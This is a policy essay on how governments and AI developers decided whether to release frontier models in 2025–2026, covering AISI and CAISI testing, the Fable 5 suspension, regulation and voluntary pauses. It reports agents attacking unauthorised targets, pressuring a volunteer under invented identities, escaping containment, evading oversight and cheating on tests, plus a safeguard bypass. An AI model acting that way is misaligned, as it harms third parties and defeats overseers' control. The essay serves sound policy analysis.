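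In AISI tests with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, Astra completed an attack on simulated software projects outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). AISI designed the situation to be tempting, so these figures don't measure how often Astra would misbehave in ordinary use. They suggest that the newer model was more likely to attack projects outside its assignment, which a customer might never notice. AISI published the result 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra, although OpenAI may have learned of it earlier.

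In July, models had made similar attacks on real people during AISI's own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise, with seven models, open internet access and the developers' filters off. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

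Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in one of its 35 (3%). The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so these percentages are not reliable estimates of how often either model would misbehave.

AISI admitted several mistakes. Its wording of some tasks had led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI had also not told agents to leave real people alone, and it had no system for monitoring the runs live. The misconduct began on 25 July, but AISI's security team noticed it only on the 28th. It then stopped all the runs within about an hour.

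AISI's accident was a serious failure, but it doesn't show that officials know too little about AI, because OpenAI and Anthropic, which build these models, also lost control of agents in their own tests the same year. The accident is better evidence that dangerous tests need strict containment, whoever runs them.

### What the American testers have

CAISI can test a downloadable model without anyone's permission. In its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability, according to AISI.

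For closed models, CAISI depends on the developers. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that by May 2026 CAISI had voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hatheway argues that such a body is not independent, and notes that CAISI describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

CAISI also started with little money. For 2024, Congress allowed its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million. Britain had given £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became UK AISI. By November 2026, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that Congress will ask how recent changes in CAISI's leadership and staff have affected its capacity and independence.

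Sceptics of government expertise can cite Hatheway's report that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, where pay is far better than at universities. AISI found that agents can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, so a government that can't afford long test runs may underestimate what a model can do.

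But testing a model takes far fewer people than building one, and AISI has found important abilities and faults with a small share of the world's researchers. I think access is the more serious problem. A developer can refuse to provide a model, or provide it too late for a proper test, and even better-paid officials could do nothing about that without a legal right to see the model.

### A voluntary review for new models

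In early May, The New York Times reported that the White House was considering a review of new models before release, possibly run by intelligence and cybersecurity officials. The review might not let the government block a model. Hatheway objected that a review without consequences is not real oversight, especially if the companies under review help design it.

Later that month the administration withdrew an order when technology executives were already at the White House for the signing, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes the withdrawal to fears that the order would make American companies less competitive.

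President Trump signed a new version of the order on 2 June. It invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to their most capable models but expressly ruled out a mandatory licence (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic intelligence, would decide which models qualified. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reported that the order contained no specific rules for safety testing. Agencies had 60 days to work out the process, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026).

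Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 a week later, before the government had a procedure for reviewing models.

### Why the government suspended Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but has stronger safeguards against hacking requests. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the American government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, and that none found a method that worked across a wide range of attacks. According to a source close to Anthropic in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company had told the government several times about the planned launch on 9 June, and officials did not object.

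Within days, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to find software weaknesses that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

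At 1 p.m. on 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic did not take them down, and that evening Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

Amazon's warning triggered the suspension, but officials already distrusted Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan cite The Washington Post's report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. After the administration approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, Anthropic added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic had also quarrelled with the Pentagon over the use of its models for autonomous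 weapons and mass surveillance.

Anthropic and the administration disagree about whether the company had a fair chance to respond. Fortune reported that Sacks wrote that the administration asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Both accounts may be true, since Anthropic considered the fault minor and officials took that as a sign that the company wasn't being serious.

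Public evidence supports Anthropic's view of the fault. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, found that the technique amounted to asking the model to "fix this code", according to Fortune (2026). She told Axios that defenders need AI models to answer this kind of question. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that at least eight other models could do the same, including Anthropic's much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

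Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but it also reports that CAISI tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Neither Axios nor Herrera and Nolan describe CAISI testing Amazon's technique before the suspension. If CAISI didn't test it, the government acted on the warning without waiting for its own experts to assess it.

This episode is the closest Musk's plan has come to being tried. Amazon develops its own AI models, but it has also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it was not simply trying to hurt a competitor. An outside company quickly found a fault, the developer thought it unimportant, and the government stepped in. The plan seems to have failed when officials had to judge how serious the warning was.

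### Getting Fable 5 back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

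The Miami Herald reports that Lutnick announced the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Less than a month earlier, the executive order had ruled out mandatory approval.

Export controls were also a poor tool for the purpose. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have kept selling Fable 5 to Americans, including criminals. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress did not design those powers for a public online AI service. The controls might also have violated the First Amendment.

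### How much risk is acceptable

Better tests alone would not have settled the dispute over Fable 5. Suppose a model receives a million programming requests a day, 100 of them from attackers. One filter blocks 90 of those 100, but also about 10,000 harmless requests (1%). A stricter filter blocks 99, but also about 50,000 harmless requests (5%). Engineers can measure these error rates, but they can't show whether blocking nine more attacks is worth blocking about 40,000 more harmless requests. That depends on how much damage the attacks could do and how many of the blocked users had urgent work, such as repairing a hospital's computers.

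Building frontier models doesn't qualify a lab to decide for everyone whether to release them. A lab may be too permissive, because it loses customers when its model refuses too often, while most of the damage from an attack falls on others. Officials may be too cautious, because the public is likely to blame them for an attack by a model they approved, but much less likely to notice a weakness that went unrepaired because they blocked a model that could have helped fix it.

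After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each bypass on four points:

- how much it adds to what an attacker can already do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone can turn it into an attack
- how easily others can find it

This would help a company explain a danger to officials, but the officials would still have to decide how much each point should count. Amazon's technique would score low on the first point, because weaker models could do the same work, and high on the last once the three words were public. The companies could agree on the weights themselves, but a legislature or an accountable regulator has a better claim to set them, because many of the people at risk don't use any of these models.

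### Review without published rules

The Fable 5 suspension made later requests from Washington harder to refuse. An anonymous source told Axios that the order had created "a de-facto licensing regime". An administration official said any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration.

In late June the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). OpenAI had already shown officials what the model could do. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the company as calling the limited release a "short-term step" towards a wider release within weeks. Outsiders can't tell whether the government found a danger in GPT-5.6, or whether OpenAI agreed because it had just seen its main rival lose two products overnight.

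At the end of July, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was truly voluntary. In October, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was still shaping how the government deals with developers, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*.

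James Pethokoukis, in a column reposted by Instapundit, cites the policy analyst Adam Thierer's objection that this informal review can delay a model with little public explanation. Pethokoukis thinks a rich company can survive such a delay, but a startup that publishes open models can't. Such a startup with six months of cash would spend a sixth of it during a 30-day review. A large lab could keep earning money from its older models, and could afford lawyers and a Washington office to find out what officials wanted.

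Reviewing only the most capable models would exempt most startups at first, but not for long if the threshold stayed fixed. AISI found in July that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag held, open models would reach the level of April's Mythos Preview between August and November. Regulators would then have to either review many more developers or raise the threshold and leave models with a dangerous ability unreviewed.

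This is a strong objection to secret and unpredictable reviews, but published criteria, a deadline and written reasons would answer much of it. Even after losing access to its own products, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

### Who can stop a release

The European Union has the clearest power over frontier models. Since August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers do not need the Commission's approval before release, so it has to find problems itself or hear of them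 from others.

American states mostly require disclosure. The table shows the main powers at the start of December 2026.

| Authority | Main powers or duties | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Tests, orders to reduce risk, withdrawal, large fines | August 2026 |
| California | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, fines | January 2026 |
| New York | Rules similar to California's | January 2027 |
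| Illinois | Annual independent audits | 2028 |
| US federal government | Voluntary early access; export controls, as used in June | Order signed June 2026 |

Tam, in *United States*, summarises the state laws and notes that Connecticut has chosen narrower rules, on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. New York's bill, as legislators passed it in 2025, would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments made the law much closer to California's.

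California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, but lets the developer decide most of what goes in it. The law applies its heaviest duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which partly answers the worry about startups. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

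California can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, far less than Europe can impose on a large developer. The developer in the earlier example saved $60 million by skipping its tests, so a single California fine would barely reduce its gain even if the fine were certain. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could face a European fine of €1.5 billion. If skipping tests saved it €60 million, the full fine would deter it as long as the chance of paying it was above 4%.

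No US federal bill requiring reviews before release had become law by late November. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the most direct one on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA a model before release, along with information about its training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model.

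If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. That protects companies from an endless review, but it could also allow the release of a dangerous model because the NSA had too few testers to finish in time. A full 60-day review would last longer than a leading model typically stays ahead of its rivals, though they would face the same wait.

The bill's chances are uncertain. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) points out that they will have to work with a Republican White House. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write that the states may move faster.

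According to an opinion article in the Observer, China already requires security assessments for some generative AI services. Its officials put more weight on content control and social stability than participants in American debates about frontier AI do. The Chinese system shows that a government can review AI services before release without ending competition between developers, but not that such a review would catch a model that helps with biological weapons.

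### Making the developer prove its case

A regulator can require a developer to produce evidence about its model, so it doesn't have to know more about the model than the developer does. Drug companies, for example, run their own clinical trials under rules set by the US Food and Drug Administration, which then judges the results. Its officials need to recognise a bad trial, which they can do without being able to invent the drug themselves.

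A regulator could set a similar test for AI. It might require a model to complete about 3,000 runs of a scenario without attacking an unauthorised target, which would give a 95% chance of catching a fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs. A model that attacked 30% of the time would have about a 3% chance of getting through even ten runs. The developer would pay for the testing, so the government would need much less computing power of its own.

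This approach works less well when a developer can choose easy tests or a model can tell it is being tested. AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. On 9 September OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn that not observing failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting. The regulator would therefore still need skilled testers to check the developer's methods and run some tests the developer did not expect.

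### Licensing private regulators

A government that can't hire enough testers could license private regulators, as the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what level of safety the regulators must achieve, and every developer would have to buy oversight from one of them. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and could withdraw their licences.

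Hadfield and Clark's proposal uses competition more carefully than Sacks's argument does, because a developer could choose its regulator but could not choose to have none. Private regulators might still compete to be lenient, as the garages and credit-rating agencies seem to have done. Losing a licence would be a severe penalty for a regulator, but the government would first have to discover that its work was bad, which is difficult when the harm is rare. The government would therefore still need testers who could recheck a sample of models. Assigning regulators at random would reduce the pressure to please developers, but it would remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want.

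California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, would have applied a weaker version of the idea. Under the original version, the state's attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, and a certified developer would gain some protection from lawsuits over harm caused by its model. That could be a strong reason for developers worried about lawsuits to join. But if the private body missed a danger, victims might find it harder to win compensation from the developer.

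Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The clearances matter most for weapons and cyberattacks, where intelligence agencies may know what real attackers still find difficult. A private tester could check whether a model answers questions about a pathogen well but not know whether those answers would help anyone the government is watching.

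### Who speaks for everyone else

A government can also represent people whom neither the labs nor their customers represent. A patient whose hospital loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model and so have no subscription to cancel, but can still vote. Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than cyberattacks, so the poll does not show support for any particular rule.

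Elected officials can use their power against companies they dislike. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it suspended Fable 5, and it published no technical findings that would let the public judge whether the dispute affected the decision. A law that required the government to publish its reasons and let the developer appeal to a court would make such abuse harder. Judges would not need AI expertise to ask whether officials had tested the model and whether they would have treated a competitor the same way.

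## How AI developers have made release decisions under competition

Unless a government steps in, the developer decides whether to release its model. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what protections a model needs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can accept or reject that advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

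Outsiders rarely learn what people say in the meetings where companies decide whether to release a model, and a company is unlikely to admit that it skipped a test to beat a competitor. Most of the evidence about competition is therefore indirect. It comes from leaks, changes in the wording of safety frameworks, and the timing of model launches and delays.

### Shorter tests and late reports

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to test its newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. Its sources blamed competition. One of GPT-4's testers told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing, so a few days of testing could have missed them.

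OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster. A few days later, it said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed tests that could keep up. This is a reasonable explanation for part of the change. But an automated test finds only the kinds of fault its designers had in mind, so it can't fully replace months of testing by people.

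OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveyed AI companies that summer, that outside testers had received both early versions of its o3 model and the final release candidates. This account contradicts the suspicion that testers saw only an unfinished model, but it doesn't address the complaint that they had too little time.

Some safety reports also came out late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July, also without a card.

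A leading model typically stays ahead for about seven weeks, so a three-week delay in reporting safety results leaves customers without them for almost half of that time. A late report doesn't prove that the developer skipped any tests, and Google described its early version as experimental.

Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish such a report by the time they release a new frontier model. A month later, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI denies the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The law gave critics a stronger complaint than a broken promise, but the dispute doesn't show that OpenAI violated the law, or that competition caused a violation.

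### Promises that depend on what rivals do

The wording of safety frameworks is more direct evidence, because two leading developers have written their competitors into the conditions. OpenAI's April 2025 framework provides that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". Before doing so, OpenAI must:

- confirm that the risk has really changed
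- announce publicly that it is making an adjustment
- judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective"

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause soon attracted criticism, but there is a sensible argument for it. If criminals can already get a dangerous ability from one company's model, a second company that withholds the same ability may protect nobody, and it will lose customers.

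The condition about overall risk is weak because small increases can add up. Suppose a careless developer's model creates a 10% yearly chance of a serious attack, and each further model with weak safeguards adds one percentage point. Five other developers could each argue that their own model added too little risk to matter, but together the five models would raise the chance to 15%. If "more protective" in the last condition means more protective than the rival, the least careful developer sets the minimum for everyone.

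OpenAI doesn't appear to have invoked the clause publicly. The clause may not last, because in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a promise to pause development if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

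This is close to how the leader behaves in the Armstrong model, where the size of its lead limits the precautions it can take without falling behind. But significant leads are rare. In June, OpenAI and Anthropic were about a week apart on Epoch AI's index, so a pledge conditional on a significant lead would almost never have required either of them to stop. Anthropic could reply that the old promise was worth little if the company would have broken it under pressure, and that a pledge that states its condition honestly is better.

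Anthropic had also weakened an earlier promise. The first version of the policy, in 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), with stricter protections at each higher level, and Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy then in force no longer included the detailed warning signs for ASL-4 that the company had promised to work out first. Anthropic called the 2023 version outdated and said it had revised the system in October 2024. It also pointed out that it had defined, in general terms, which capabilities would require ASL-4.

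Opus 4 was the first model to which Anthropic applied the stricter ASL-3 protections, so the company tightened its safeguards even as it withdrew a promise about the future. A change in a framework's wording is therefore weak evidence of how carefully a developer treats the model it is about to release.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. He called the break-in the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). His accusation that OpenAI took safety shortcuts to move faster mainly concerns how the company developed and tested models internally, which a review just before release would not have covered.

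California alleges that OpenAI kept testing stronger models despite evidence that its security couldn't reliably contain them (TheWrap, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs before the Hugging Face hack that agents were escaping, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled its tests (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Some agents allegedly gained administrator access to OpenAI's critical systems.

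OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Because this figure comes from the company, it is better supported than an outside estimate would be. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

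OpenAI responded that California's lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem every major lab has identified. It cited the technical and independent reports it had published and its stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Anthropic, Google and Meta also reported that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. This partly supports the reply, because it makes OpenAI's culture less likely to be the whole explanation. Competition could still be a cause, since all four companies compete with one another. Inexperience could also explain the accidents, since until recently a model that escaped its test environment could have done little harm. Internal messages in which staff asked for more time and managers refused would be much better evidence of a shortcut, and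 the lawsuit may reveal some.

California wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court could count many more violations, for instance if it found that OpenAI had misled many customers, but the orders could still matter more than the penalties.

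According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists. Even if the report is right, the company may have moved the team's work elsewhere.

### Models that developers held back

Developers have also delayed models despite pressure to release them quickly. An early case was Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. According to Bloomberg's account, summarised in Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were rushing out their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He gave the team time for more tests, a decision he described as painful. After almost a week, the team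 concluded that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, and Anthropic released it.

xAI had released Grok 3 a week before Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 three days after it. Amodei therefore held the model back at a competitive moment. But the delay was short, and nobody knows what he would have done if the tests had gone badly and the repairs had needed three months.

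In April 2026 Anthropic made a larger sacrifice when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. By June its closest rival, OpenAI, had released GPT-5.5, which could complete the same simulated attack on a company network as Mythos. Anthropic's restraint therefore delayed the spread of this ability by weeks or months at most. The limited release also brought Anthropic publicity by making the model seem dangerous and therefore impressive, although the UK's AI Security Institute confirmed that it was unusually good at hacking.

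### The pauses of August and September

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities. Its framework requires adequate safeguards at that level even during development, so the company slowed its work on Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It stopped any activity with the model that didn't meet new security rules, and promised to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model's hacking abilities before release (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

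On 18 August OpenAI revealed that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold while the company trained and tested models on a smaller scale. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI rebuilt the systems in which it trains and tests models, which delayed its research. It also began monitoring far more of what its models do, and the monitored work needs about 20% more computing power as a result. If monitoring raises a serious alarm that staff can't dismiss within 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the activity.

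These were real sacrifices, and they are good evidence that a company in a close race can slow down without being legally required to. They also show that a company's framework can affect its decisions even when the company is free to rewrite the framework.

OpenAI still moved quickly. It confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level, and began releasing the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning. The Financial Times saw the launch as an attempt to retake the technical lead from Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra still sometimes tried to evade human oversight. OpenAI may have been right that four weeks was enough to make the model safe to release, but it made that decision itself, when every further week would have helped its rivals.

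OpenAI faced other pressures besides competition. Altman said the company paused because models were improving faster than expected and it had promised to step in when safety work fell behind (EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited the Hugging Face incident. A coalition of state attorneys general was demanding answers about that incident (the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). OpenAI also had a selfish reason to contain its agents if, as California alleges, some of them had taken control of its systems.

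Anthropic reacted similarly to its own accidents. In a post on 31 August, it disclosed that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI paused work again in September. After an agent in training got around restrictions on internet access, the company suspended training and other work with tools for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Then, on 28 September, it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. ITPro reported that the new agent hadn't stayed within the scope of its tasks.

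The GPT-6.1 case best fits Sacks's argument. A business that asks an agent to repair one database doesn't want it to break into another, so OpenAI would probably have lost customers by releasing the model. By November, Gray Swan was publishing results for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which rarely cheated on the tests. The delay may have produced a better product, although Gray Swan didn't test whether it did.

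The same incentive would be much weaker if GPT-6.1 had done exactly what every customer asked, including the criminals.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In mid-September, after Amodei called for a slower pace and his competitors agreed, TechRadar complained in *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* that nobody had named a model that would be released later as a result. Two weeks later OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1, but because of the model's behaviour, not as part of a general slowdown.

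In late November, Amodei said Anthropic would postpone the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if safety work had not progressed enough by then. No particular accident prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, and it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop the next one (Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

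This is stronger evidence of voluntary restraint than the August pauses, because Anthropic wasn't responding to a fault in the model it delayed. It also seems to go further than the company's policy requires. Amodei said that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic is very unlikely to have believed that it had a large lead when it delayed the model.

The six-week delay is still small given how fast Anthropic now works. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, losing six weeks means losing about 12 weeks of progress at the old pace, but the company would still make about 92 weeks' worth in the remaining 46 weeks of the year. If anything, this overstates the loss, since Anthropic can continue other research while training waits.

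Anthropic also had commercial reasons to delay. It had just raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public, so it could afford to wait. It is moving staff to safety and security work and building new systems to prevent theft of its models, which are its most valuable property. Anthropic was also asking the government to slow everyone down, and it looked more convincing if it slowed down first.

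### Whether customers and investors punished restraint

The table sets out what each developer gave up and what its competitors did around the same time.

| Model or work held back | What the developer gave up | What competitors did | Another reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Almost a week | Released Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 | Anthropic's framework called for tests |
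| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General sales | Released GPT-5.5 | Publicity |
| OpenAI's training, August 2026 | Two weeks of some training, longer for its largest run | Released Grok 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.1 | The Hugging Face incident and pressure from states |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | An October launch | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon | Customers want agents that obey |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | At least six weeks | Too early to tell | Cash from the share sale, better security |

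In every case where enough time has passed to tell, competitors kept releasing models, so none of these decisions slowed the industry much. This doesn't show that competitors took advantage of a delay, because most of them had probably planned their launches months before.

OpenAI probably did not lose many customers during its pause. The Business Times put the company's annualised revenue at more than $40 billion in mid-August, while the pause was in effect, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion at the end of September. These figures can't show how much the pause cost OpenAI, because they may not be comparable and the company began selling Astra between the two dates.

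Investors didn't punish Anthropic for its delay either. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. A single day is weak evidence, especially since the company had been public for only a few days and its value had already fallen from $2 trillion to around $1.3 trillion. Amodei described earlier launch delays as costly.

If short delays do developers so little harm, competition may leave them more freedom than they claim. That would support Sacks, who told them to slow down without asking for permission. But every delay in the table was short, apart from the open-ended limits on Mythos Preview. A developer might keep its customers through a six-week delay because they expect something better soon, but lose them if the delay lasts six months.

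### How a safety practice spreads

Amodei thinks that competition can also improve safety through a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes how recruits spread responsible practices. When someone joins Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done this, other companies almost always "become much more interested" in the practice. He adds that customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect, and that the effect is stronger when Anthropic is the leading company.

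The mechanism is plausible because very few people can build a frontier model, and losing several of them to a competitor hurts a developer. But Amodei doesn't name a practice that spread this way or a company that copied one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, also suggests that a candidate who wants a job at Anthropic might praise its safety work to fit in, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts people. He thinks the effect is usually good anyway.

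His more serious objection is that Anthropic has to stay near the front for its example to matter, so it pushes its competitors towards more powerful models as well as better safety practices. Amodei accepts this tension. He argues that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, though he doesn't quantify these losses in the essay.

Safety frameworks are the best-known example of a practice that spread. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and other leading companies followed.

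| Developer | First safety framework | What governments were doing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Britain was preparing the first AI safety summit |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | The summit had taken place a month earlier |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | The Seoul summit was days away |
| Meta and xAI (a draft) | February 2025 | The deadline set in Seoul had arrived |

Imitation could explain OpenAI's framework, which came three months after Anthropic's. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for researchers, so Amodei's mechanism should have worked fastest there. Government pressure better explains the later frameworks. Meta and xAI had been competing for the same researchers all along, but they published theirs only when the deadline arrived for a promise they had made at an international summit.

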